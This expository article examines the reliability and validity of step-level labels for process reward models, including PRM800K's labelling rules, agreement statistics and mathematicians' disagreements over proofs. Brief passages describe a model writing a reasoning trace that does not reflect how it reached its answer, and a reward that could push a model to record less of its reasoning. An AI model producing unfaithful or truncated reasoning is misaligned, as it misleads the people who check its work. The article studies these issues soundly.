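# Reliability and validity of step-level labels for supervising reasoning

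## What is a step-level label, and how is its quality measured?

A step-level label is a judgement about one step of a language model's reasoning, usually "right", "wrong" or "neutral". Language models are programs that generate text, and current ones usually write out their working before they answer a mathematics question, because this improves their results. Researchers call this working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, and they divide it into steps, which may be lines, paragraphs or numbered claims. Both people and models write these labels. Developers use them to train new models and to check the output of existing ones.

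Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that simple rules for splitting a solution into steps, such as "split at every blank line," produce steps of uneven size, because the layout depends on the text the model learned from. A step can be a single equation in one dataset and a paragraph with four equations in another.

### A right answer through a wrong step

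A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is three times its numerator, minus 7. What is the numerator? The problem comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper that did much to popularise step labels. Here is an invented solution to it:

1. Let the numerator be x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
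3. Multiplying out, 5x = 6x + 14.
4. Subtracting 6x from both sides, −x = 14.
5. So x = 14.

The answer is correct because 14/35 is 2/5. But step 3 has the wrong sign (it should read 6x − 14), and step 5 drops a minus sign, which happens to cancel the first error. A first-error label marks the earliest wrong step in a solution, which here is step 3.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 (roughly one in six) contained a reasoning error.

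### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains a model on the final result alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward as 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The solution above earns 1, so its faulty third line is rewarded too. Process supervision gives feedback on the intermediate steps, and the reward for a whole solution is the sum of its step rewards. The learner can read every step in both cases, but under outcome supervision, as defined in *The Critical Horizon* (2026), it gets no verdict on individual steps.

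Step-level labels are more expensive to collect than outcome labels. Outcome supervision can cover thousands of problems with only an answer key, whereas judging each step may require an expert or a formal proof checker. The advantage of step labels is that they show where a solution went wrong, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is an error somewhere. Lightman and colleagues had their annotators stop at the first wrong step, partly to keep the cost down.

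*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. Without a reward model, training on final answers and training on worked solutions gave similar shares of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But one model trained on final answers made a faulty step in 12.4% of its solutions with correct answers, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on step labels.

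A process reward model (PRM) learns from labelled solutions to score the steps of new ones. Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels. At the end of each step, their PRM estimates the probability that the step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives one score for the solution. If a PRM assigned the five steps above 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, the solution would score about 0.05. An error-free solution with 0.97 on each of its five steps would score about 0.86.

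Developers use these scores in two main ways, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as parts of a loop. They can generate many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. They can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the solving model more likely to write steps that score well. The resulting solutions can then supply data for the next PRM, so an error in the original labels can affect later models too.

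### Reliable labels can still be wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same item agree. Validity is how well a label measures the property it is supposed to measure.

Suppose two graders, short of time, check only the last line of the algebra solution, confirm that 14/35 is 2/5, and mark all five steps right. Over a thousand solutions graded this way, they might agree perfectly. Their labels would be completely reliable but would measure only whether the final answer is correct, which an answer key already shows. High agreement is especially easy to misread with model judges, because one model run twice with little randomness will nearly always give the same labels, whatever those labels measure.

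If two raters name different steps as the first wrong one, at least one of them is mistaken, so low reliability limits validity. It can also make a reported result less certain. The 12.4% that Uesato and colleagues report is an average over raters. It falls to 2.1% if a solution counts as faulty only when both raters find an error, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough. The corresponding range for the 3.8% is 0.5% to 7.1%. The two ranges overlap, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

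### Four things a step label might measure

Whether a label is valid depends on which property of the step it is meant to measure. It could measure whether the step is sound, makes a right answer likely, makes useful progress, or is faithful. Step 3 of the algebra solution shows that a step can have some of these properties without the others.

A step is sound if it is true and follows from what precedes it. (Lee and Hockenmaier, like many papers, call this property "validity", which is easy to confuse with the validity of a label.) A step can meet one condition without the other. Step 4 follows from step 3 but is false, while step 5 is true but does not follow from step 4. Step 3 fails both conditions, so anyone judging soundness has to mark it wrong.

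To estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, researchers usually have a model continue from that step several times and count how many of these continuations, called rollouts, reach the known answer. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts from step 3 reach 14, because the model notices the sign error or makes a second error that offsets it. The estimated chance of success is then 0.25. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a rule that labels a step as right if any of eight rollouts succeeds. That rule would label step 3 as right despite its sign error.

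Progress is the change in that chance:

progress of a step = chance of a right answer after the step − chance before it

A step's progress is the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. If 7 of 8 rollouts succeeded from step 2, and step 3 lowered the chance of success from 0.875 to 0.25, then step 3's progress is −0.625. A step that only restates the question would be sound but score about zero. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards should measure progress rather than mathematical correctness, since a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. Their position is reasonable if the goal is right answers, but poor if people need to rely on the argument itself.

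Progress and chance of success also depend on which model continues the solution. A very strong model might correct the sign every time and succeed in 8 of 8 rollouts both before and after step 3, so the step would have zero progress even though it is plainly false. Progress can also be defined more loosely, by counting a step if it lies on a known correct solution. Measuring it this way requires a reference solution but no rollouts.

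Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace faithful if the written steps match what the model actually used to reach its answer. The model may have carried the wrong sign through to step 5, or it may have settled on 14 early and written steps that ended there. The text is the same in both cases, so testing faithfulness requires experiments, such as altering a step to see whether the answer changes as it should. Nwadike and colleagues stress that a faithful trace can still be wrong, because a model can rely on a mistake. Lee and Hockenmaier find that many papers instead use "faithful" to mean consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to soundness.

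Much of the disagreement about step labels comes from mixing these properties. A single instruction can mix them. For example, Uesato and colleagues had annotators flag a step if it was incorrect, or if no correct solution was reachable without undoing it. Mixing also occurs when a PRM is trained on labels for one property and evaluated on another, which Lee and Hockenmaier describe as common practice.

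Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM trained on human correctness labels with one trained on rollout labels. At finding the first error in a solution, the PRM with human labels scored 56.5 and the PRM with rollout labels 40.1, on a 100-point scale that combines accuracy on faulty and error-free solutions. At picking the best of eight solutions, judged by the final answer, the PRM with rollout labels did slightly better, scoring 65.9% against 64.9%, but a simple majority vote among the eight answers beat both with 66.2%. Someone who ran only the selection test would have missed the 16-point gap in finding errors.

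### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of steps on which two raters agree. It flatters them when most steps are right. Take 100 steps, of which each rater marks 10 wrong, and suppose the raters agree on 90:

| | Rater B: right | Rater B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: right | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A: wrong | 5 | 5 |

Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement that chance would produce:

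kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both raters scattered their 10 "wrong" marks at random, they would both say "right" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the steps and both say "wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

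The drop from 90% to 0.44 is justified because, in the table, each rater marked 10 steps as wrong and the other rater confirmed only half of them.

A well-known problem with kappa is that it depends on how common each label is, even when the rate of agreement stays the same. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and passed or failed each dog for breeding. They agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. In a hypothetical version where the researchers made passes and fails about equally common, agreement stayed at 88% and kappa rose to 0.77. Kappas from two sets of solutions are therefore hard to compare if one set contains many more wrong steps. Kowalska and colleagues also warn that the verbal scales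 that translate kappa into "fair" or "good" are somewhat arbitrary.

Some statisticians prefer a coefficient that is less sensitive to this imbalance. In the simulations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, kappa starts to fall once one category covers more than about 60% of the items, while an alternative called AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. This is a doubtful advantage for step labels, since the wrong steps matter most and are usually rare. Reporting agreement separately for each category is more informative. Agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on fails for the dogs, and it is 94% on right steps and 50% on wrong ones for the 100 steps above.

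Olympiad graders give a whole proof between 0 and 7 points, and there a plain kappa would treat a 6 against a 7 as no better than a 0 against a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of the gap:

weight = (grade A − grade B)² / 49

QWK = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A one-point gap has a weight of 1/49 (about 0.02), a three-point gap has 9/49 (about 0.18), and a seven-point gap has the full weight of 1. One seven-point gap therefore counts as much as 49 one-point gaps.

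As a result, QWK penalizes small differences only lightly. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade them. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their QWK was 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an acceptable level for automated scoring in education, but note that this is not a universal rule. Two experts can therefore exceed that level and still differ on the exact grade in about two cases out of five. Even when both award a 5, they may have deducted points for different lines.

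### Detecting an error and locating it

Detection means correctly saying whether a solution contains an error. Localisation means correctly naming the step where the first error occurs. A judge who wrongly places the first error in the algebra solution at step 5 has detected the error but failed to locate it.

Detection and localisation need separate scores. For detection, Yeadon and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions that the judge flags and the share of clean solutions that the judge passes. A judge who never flags anything gets 0.5, however few faulty solutions there are. For localisation, they use the share of all faulty solutions for which the judge both flags the solution and names the right step.

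They define the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim. They chose not to ask which step did the most damage, because that requires a further, less reliable judgement. Annotators still had difficulty locating the error. In a pilot, six annotators read the same 18 solutions, and pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64% when a difference of one step was allowed. The sample is small, though the gap between 86% and 43% is wide.

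The location of the first error is what matters for training a PRM, because every step before it is labeled correct. If the first error in the algebra solution is at step 3 but an annotator places it at step 5, the annotator has still correctly judged the whole solution to be wrong, but the PRM is trained on steps 3 and 4 as examples of correct reasoning.

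## What are annotators told to judge?

A "wrong" label means whatever annotators were told to count as wrong, and their instructions vary a good deal between projects. PRM800K is a useful example because OpenAI released its instructions with the data. The dataset dates from 2023, and its solutions come from a version of GPT-4 far weaker than current models, but later projects borrowed its three-way ratings.

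### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues had their model solve problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and write one step per line. Human labellers rated each line as positive, neutral or negative. The paper defines these ratings twice, and the definitions don't quite match. The main text reserves "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also moves towards the solution, and any other step is negative. So "neutral" could mean that the labeller has doubts about a step, or that the step is fine but doesn't advance the solution. The labellers' instructions are closer to the second meaning. In them, the ratings are called Great, Okay and Bad, and Okay covers steps that repeat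 a fact, stall or just offer encouragement.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several candidates for each next step and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. Many of the resulting solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, labellers read a finished solution and stopped at the first negative step.

Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer but no worked solution. They thought the answer could help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings, but that a worked solution might bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

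In the second phase, labellers could infer more than that from the answer. Lightman and colleagues selected "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their best PRM scored highly but which had a wrong final answer. They did this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase, so a labeller who compared the last line with the answer would usually know that there was a mistake to find. This makes the labels a poor guide to how often the same people would miss an error when nothing prompted them to look for one.

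The selection also excluded solutions with faulty steps but correct answers, like the algebra example above. Such a solution could enter the second phase only if the researchers added it by hand or the automatic grader misgraded its answer. PRM800K must therefore contain few of these solutions, for which step labels add the most information beyond an answer key.

Before the second phase, every labeller took a 30-question screening test. The researchers had marked which steps a labeller could reasonably call wrong, and they admitted people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In each later round, they mixed in 10 to 20 more check problems at random. They used the results to remove labellers whose work had got worse and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

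The 75% threshold is fairly loose. If it applies to whole questions, 23 out of 30 was enough to pass, and two labellers who each matched the researchers on 23 might agree with each other on only 16. The threshold is also for agreement with the researchers. Lightman and colleagues give no figure for agreement between labellers, so the reliability of the best-known set of step labels is an open question. Someone could calculate that figure from the public data, which include an anonymous code for each labeller and flags for the screening and check questions that every labeller received.

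### True steps that count as bad

A step must be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful to be rated Great. "Verifiable" means that the labeller can confirm the step in about 30 seconds, if necessary with a calculator or a quick web search for a theorem. If checking the step takes pencil and paper, the labeller must mark it Bad, even if it turns out to be true.

PRM800K records a Bad step as −1, whether the step is false or just too compressed. If a solution skips half a page of correct trigonometry and states a correct identity, the labeller should reject that step and stop labelling the solution. A PRM trained on these labels will therefore give low scores to some correct steps. This is useful if people are going to read the solutions, since it favours text they can follow, but it misleads anyone who takes the score as the probability that the step is correct, which is how Lightman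 and colleagues describe it.

The time limit also depends on the labeller. The instructions allow more time for someone who is rusty in the topic, so one labeller could pass a jump that another would fail.

The line between Great and Okay is even less clear. One example in the instructions asks for the last digit of 2^10000, and the solution lists powers of 2 one by one. The first few lines are Great because they help reveal a pattern. Somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10, the labeller should switch to Okay, because the solution is now stalling instead of stating the pattern. The instructions say labellers needn't be completely systematic about such cases. This is sensible, but two labellers who switch at different lines will lower any three-way measure of agreement even if they agree about the mathematics.

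### Which step loses a root?

The equation x² + x = 0 has two solutions, 0 and −1. The instructions discuss an attempt that finds only one of them:

1. The equation is the same as x(x + 1) = 0.
2. If x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

Step 1 is Great. Step 2 is Great or perhaps Okay, because it is true as stated but leaves it unclear what happens when x is 0. Step 3 is Bad because the solution never considers that case.

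An omission has no line of its own, so a first-error label has to go on a nearby line. *STEPS* (2026) describes a training method where a model marks the faulty segments of wrong solutions. Its rule for omissions, unlike OpenAI's, is to mark the segment immediately before the gap. The missing case belongs after step 2, so under this rule step 2 is the error, although it is labeled correct in PRM800K. Even under this rule, the choice of step 2 isn't certain, because the error types in *STEPS* include both "missed case" and "premature conclusion", and the second fits step 3 better.

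*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains step labels for 200 model solutions, mostly to olympiad problems. If a proof as a whole misses a case, the annotators mark its last step wrong, which is step 3 in this example. If the gap is in the derivation of an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result and every step that depends on it. If the solution had a line after step 2 saying "so the equation reduces to x + 1 = 0", the first step marked wrong would be that line instead of the answer.

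The instructions also include a version of the example written as a proof that every solution is an integer. After step 2, the proof states that −1 is an integer and "we are done", followed by "QED". OpenAI's labellers were supposed to reject the "QED". Yeadon and colleagues place the error at the earliest false statement, including false statements about the solution's own reasoning, so their rule would probably place it one line earlier, at "we are done".

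All of these rules are defensible, but a PRM trained under one rule and tested under another will score lower on localisation even when it has found the right mistake. If step 2 had simply been "divide by x", annotators following any of these rules would have marked step 2 as the error.

Annotators can find no faulty step in some solutions that reach a wrong answer. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, excludes these solutions. This removes cases where annotators missed an error, but may also remove solutions whose only fault is an omission. The remaining errors are then easier to locate than errors in general.

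### The choices behind a labelling scheme

Omitted cases are only one of the situations that need a rule. Three schemes handle the others as follows:

| Situation | Lightman and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification left out | Bad if checking needs pencil and paper | Wrong if the step is an unfounded leap | Passes if plausible and not false |
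| Abandoned attempt | Passes if it was reasonable to try | No separate rule | Passes unless it contains a false claim |
| Error that the solution later repairs | Still the first error | Still wrong | Still the first error |
| Step that follows from an earlier error | No label | Wrong | No label |
| True but useless step | Usually neutral | Right | Right |

Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, and Yeadon and colleagues asked for numbered steps with one logical operation each. Text without such structure has to be split some other way. *StepWiser* (2025) compares splitting at blank lines with having a model divide the text into self-contained chunks, and reports that the model's chunks are more coherent.

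How a solution is divided into steps also affects its score. Splitting the error-free five-step solution above into ten steps of 0.97 each would lower its score from 0.86 to 0.74. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, correct for this by taking the nth root of the product for a solution with n steps, which gives 0.97 in both cases. When they used the uncorrected product as a reward, average rewards fell once a solution had more than three steps, which could teach a model to write down less of its reasoning.

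OpenAI's labellers were told to avoid working out justifications that a solution left out, but the annotators for *Hard2Verify* had to do this. If a solution said that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they worked out whether it did, and passed the step if the argument held. They could consult official solutions and use the web, Python, Mathematica and language models. Grading one solution took them 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63.

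In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The annotators rejected the step because equality at one point does not justify the general claim. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, the step would be an error only if the general claim were false. That rule is reasonable for physics calculations, where the steps are mostly a means to an answer, but it would be too lenient for a proof, whose purpose is to justify its conclusion.

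OpenAI told annotators to accept a wrong turn if a smart person might have tried it, because it wanted the model to learn how to recover, but to reject an attempt that leads to an immediately obvious dead end. Yeadon and colleagues also accept abandoned attempts, but not false claims made along the way. If a solution uses bad algebra to reject an approach, the bad algebra counts as the first error, even if nothing later depends on it. They settled on this rule after a pilot in which exploration was the largest source of disagreement.

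Under a first-error rule, a solution that corrects a step 2 error in step 3 gets the same label as one that never corrects it. This penalizes models that check their own work, although the label for step 2 itself is accurate.

Rollout labels tend to have the opposite problem, marking a wrong step as correct when a continuation later repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find continuations that explicitly correct the step, and counts them as failures for that step.

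**Building on an error.** OpenAI's labellers would have stopped at step 3 of the algebra solution, which is false, and never judged step 4, which follows from it. *Hard2Verify* counts a step as wrong if it relies on a wrong one, so steps 3, 4 and 5 are all wrong under its rules. Its guidelines give the example of a solution that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The second step is wrong even though the addition is correct. In *STEPS*, annotators are asked to identify only root causes.

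The annotators for *Hard2Verify* marked 780 of 1,860 steps wrong, including some that only inherited an earlier mistake. Shares of wrong steps and agreement figures are therefore not comparable between datasets with different labeling rules. Annotators who agree on the first error will also tend to agree on the steps that depend on it, so marking inherited errors can make a scheme look more reliable even if the annotators are no better at finding mistakes.

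Annotation schemes differ on how to label a step that is true but useless. Yeadon and colleagues pass a true statement even if it is irrelevant. Li and colleagues call a correct step neutral if it doesn't help, but negative if it is irrelevant to the question. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a model judge sorts the steps of right-answer solutions into useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error. Only useful steps are rewarded, and the other four kinds are penalized by different amounts. The model being trained could therefore be penalized for a correct line of routine arithmetic, which makes sense if the aim is concise reasoning, but the penalty is little evidence of whether the step is sound.

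The meaning of a neutral rating can change within one dataset. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) describes a scheme that relabels a neutral step as correct if the final answer is right and incorrect if it is wrong. Two identical neutral steps can therefore get opposite labels if only one of their solutions reaches the right answer.

It would be better to record soundness and usefulness separately. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) nearly does this. Its model judge first rates a step as valid, invalid or valid with a minor issue, and then rates its progress as substantial, moderate, minimal or harmful. Eliminating an important possibility counts as substantial progress, so a well-explored dead end can get a high progress rating. However, the two ratings aren't fully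 separate, because the judge must also rate irrelevant steps as invalid.

### What the best-of-N results test

Lightman and colleagues evaluated their PRM by best-of-N selection. They generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training, selected the solution that the PRM scored highest for each problem, and checked its final answer automatically. The selected answer was correct for 78.2% of the problems.

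They compared the PRM with majority voting and with an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. The PRM did better than both for every number of solutions they tried, and its lead grew as the number increased. They then ran a similar test on 234 recent exam questions, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
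| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The ORM had about ten times as much training data, chosen at random, while the PRM was trained mostly on convincing solutions with wrong answers. So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on the same solutions and varied only the kind of feedback. At every dataset size, the models trained on step labels were better at selecting correct solutions than those trained on outcome labels.

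This is good evidence that feedback on steps helps a reward model pick correct answers. It can't show whether the human labels were accurate, because the small models learned from the large PRM's judgements, including any mistakes the large PRM had learned from those labels.

The main test can't show it either, since it checks only final answers.

The test score depends little on such details as how neutral labels are treated. Counting neutral steps as positive gave the 78.2% result, and counting them as negative gave 77.4%, a difference of four problems out of 500. When Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by its weakest step instead of the product, the order reversed, with 77.6% for neutral as positive and 77.8% for neutral as negative. Since redefining a whole category changed the score so little, a fair number of labelling mistakes could also go undetected by this test.

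Lightman and colleagues print a few incorrect solutions that their PRM wrongly accepted. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model correctly counts 30 possible outcomes, but then counts only five ways to swap balls of the same colour, one for each colour. There are actually ten, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, so the answer should be 1/3, not 1/6. The faulty line is short and clear and takes much less than 30 seconds to read, and a hurried labeller could easily pass it too.

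## How far do mathematicians agree when they judge proofs?

Researchers in mathematics education have asked mathematicians to judge proofs, mostly short ones at undergraduate level. Their results give a rough idea of how much agreement a labelling project can expect if it hires experts. Several of the researchers also asked the mathematicians for their reasons, which helps to explain why they disagreed.

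Mathematicians sometimes disagree about whether a proof is valid, though a common view used to be that they hardly ever do. Selden and Selden, mathematicians who study how students read proofs, wrote in 2003 of "remarkably uniform agreement", but *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, by Inglis and Alcock, points out that they hadn't tested this. Two later studies gave 20 mathematicians two short proofs, one that Selden and Selden had considered clearly valid and one they had considered clearly invalid. According to *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, only 14 of the 20 judged the first proof valid, and only 12 judged the second invalid.

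### A true step with no justification

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed 109 research-active mathematicians the same argument. It was meant to prove that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c, a standard result of first-year calculus. The researchers described it as a submission to the *Mathematical Gazette*, an expository journal, and asked the mathematicians whether it was valid.

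The argument depends on swapping a limit and an integral, which isn't always allowed. Take a spike next to zero with height n and width 1/n. Its area is 1 for every n, so the limit of the areas is 1. But as n grows, the spike gets so narrow that it misses any point you choose, so the limit of the function is 0 everywhere, and the integral of that limit is 0. The swap is valid in the calculus argument, but the author never explained why.

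Of the 109 mathematicians, 29 (27%) called the argument valid and 80 (73%) called it invalid. Two of them picked at random would agree about 61% of the time. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted the argument, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians.

To check whether any of the 29 had overlooked the swap, the researchers told everyone that another mathematician had objected to its lack of justification. More than 80% thought the objection was reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said that it wasn't enough to make the argument invalid. So at most five of the acceptances look like oversights.

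Of the 80 mathematicians who had rejected the argument, 24% (about 19) agreed that the swap alone wasn't enough to make it invalid. They may have objected to something else. If so, two mathematicians who both answered "invalid" could have objected to different lines.

Inglis and colleagues also found that the mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This may be because one flaw is enough to reject an argument, while accepting it means trusting all of it. A project that settled disputes by using the more confident rater's label would tend to choose "wrong".

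### Consensus on ordinary proofs

A later study looks much more reassuring. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. Two were typical textbook proofs, one was a picture, one relied on a computer, and one only checked examples. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, give the percentages. The last column below is the chance that two randomly chosen participants would agree, calculated from the share who accepted the argument:

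| Argument | Study | Accepted by | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two textbook proofs | Weber and Czocher | over 98% | over 96% |
| Examples only | Weber and Czocher | 0% | 100% |
| Computer-assisted | Weber and Czocher | 62% | 53% |
| Visual | Weber and Czocher | 39% | 52% |
| Calculus, swap unjustified | Inglis and colleagues | 27% | 61% |

The mathematicians regarded the visual and computer-assisted arguments as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently, so disagreement about these kinds of proof is predictable. The disagreement over the calculus argument is more troubling because that argument looks like ordinary mathematics.

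The calculus result is more relevant to step labels because model-written solutions often leave out a justification but seldom rest on a picture. Mathematicians agreed almost perfectly on the other three arguments, but these were easy cases. None was a normal-looking proof with a mistake hidden in the middle, which is what a step labeller most needs to catch.

### Judging one line at a time

Weber's *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* is the closest study in this literature to step labelling. Weber interviewed eight research-active mathematicians at a regional American university, asking them to think aloud as they read up to eight arguments in number theory. He told them that students in an introductory proof course had written the first four, and that the other four were like those a mathematician might submit to an expository journal.

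Between them, they read 225 assertions that they could reasonably judge. They accepted 122 at once, without comment. They rejected 20, and in six cases they couldn't decide. For the remaining 77, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the assertion. The reasons varied a good deal in strength:

- In 15 cases they worked out a short proof of the assertion.
- In 33 cases they gave an informal argument and left out substantial details.
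- In 19 cases they relied on examples alone.
- The other 10 explanations didn't fit any category.

One of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study checked the assertion that 3 raised to an even power, plus 1, always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. He or she tried 3² + 1 = 10, said "that seems fine", and moved on. The assertion is true, but one example doesn't prove it. Weber suggests that in such cases the readers may have been aiming for high confidence instead of certainty, or may have seen how to turn the example into a proof. Weber and colleagues also describe a survey of 54 mathematicians with experience of refereeing papers. In that survey, 43% said that when they were unsure about a statement in a proof, it was not uncommon for them to check it on one or more carefully chosen examples and then read on, while 28% disagreed.

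A "right" label from an expert can therefore mean that the expert has proved the step or that the step passed a quick test. Most often in this study, it would have meant that nothing looked wrong. If a dataset records all three as +1, its users can't tell which one the expert meant.

Weber's mathematicians mostly reached the same verdicts on whole arguments. On six of the eight arguments, everyone who felt able to judge agreed, but this leaves out those who didn't feel able to. On one published proof, four of the eight mathematicians accepted the argument and the other four couldn't tell whether a particular line was justified. Those four would have had to guess if they had been labellers who could choose only "right" or "wrong".

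On a seventh argument, the only dissenter objected to the awkward presentation of the first three lines. The real dispute was over the remaining one, which is the "invalid" proof from Selden and Selden's pair. It is meant to show that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n:

1. Let n be an integer such that n² = 3x, where x is any integer.
2. Then 3 divides n².
3. Since n² = 3x, n · n = 3x.
4. Thus 3 divides n.

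Line 4 is true, but the student left out the reason, which is a well-known theorem: if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. All eight mathematicians noticed this, but they couldn't settle whether the student was allowed to use the theorem. One argued that nobody would set this problem to students who already had the theorem, so the student must have skipped the main point. Five rejected the proof in the end, two accepted it with reservations, and one said he couldn't judge it without knowing what the course had covered.

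Nobody disagreed about the mathematics here. The question was underspecified, and the eight mathematicians filled in the missing part in different ways.

According to Inglis and Alcock, a reader checking such a line has to notice that it needs a reason, work out which reason the author had in mind, and decide whether that reason is good enough. They recorded eye movements and found that mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more than beginning undergraduates did, which suggests that the mathematicians put more effort into finding the unstated reasons. Undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features. This is one argument for using experts as labellers, but experts who find the same unstated reason can still disagree about whether the author should have stated it.

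### Marks out of ten

Graders also have to decide how many points to deduct for a flaw. Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, asked four mathematicians to score seven proofs of elementary theorems out of 10. For five of the seven proofs, the highest and lowest scores were at least 3 points apart.

This measure may overstate the disagreement, because it compares only the highest and lowest of four scores. Scores of 10, 10, 10 and 7 would count as 3 points apart, even though half of the pairs of graders agree exactly. With four graders and seven proofs, the study can show that large gaps occur, but not how common they are among mathematicians in general.

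The four professors largely shared the same criteria. They agreed that the most important qualities of a well-written proof are logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence that the writer understands the proof. They differed in how much attention they paid to notation, layout and grammar, but agreed that these should count for little in the score. Moore traces the difficulty of grading to judgements about how serious an error was and what the student was thinking when making it, and shared criteria don't settle either question.

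In a second interview, the professors marked three of the proofs again after reading one another's marks and comments. A changed mark could mean that the grader was inconsistent or that a colleague had given a good reason to change it, so this isn't a clean test of whether graders agree with themselves.

### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) interviewed nine research-active mathematicians at one American university about three short proofs, each with small pieces left out, such as the definition of a new variable. The interviewer first said that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and asked whether they were correct and suitable for teaching. The interviewer then presented the same proofs as a student's work and asked for a verdict and a mark out of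 10. The mathematicians also marked complete versions of the proofs.

Most of the mathematicians accepted the colleague's proofs and were more critical when the author was a student. One said she had read the colleague's proofs assuming they would be correct. Five said explicitly that the gaps weren't much of a problem in a lecture, and one of them thought a gap in a textbook was good because it made students think.

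This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a lecturer who skips a step can almost certainly fill it in, but a student may not know how. The mathematicians were also judging different things, namely whether a lecturer's proof would work in class and how many points a student's proof deserved.

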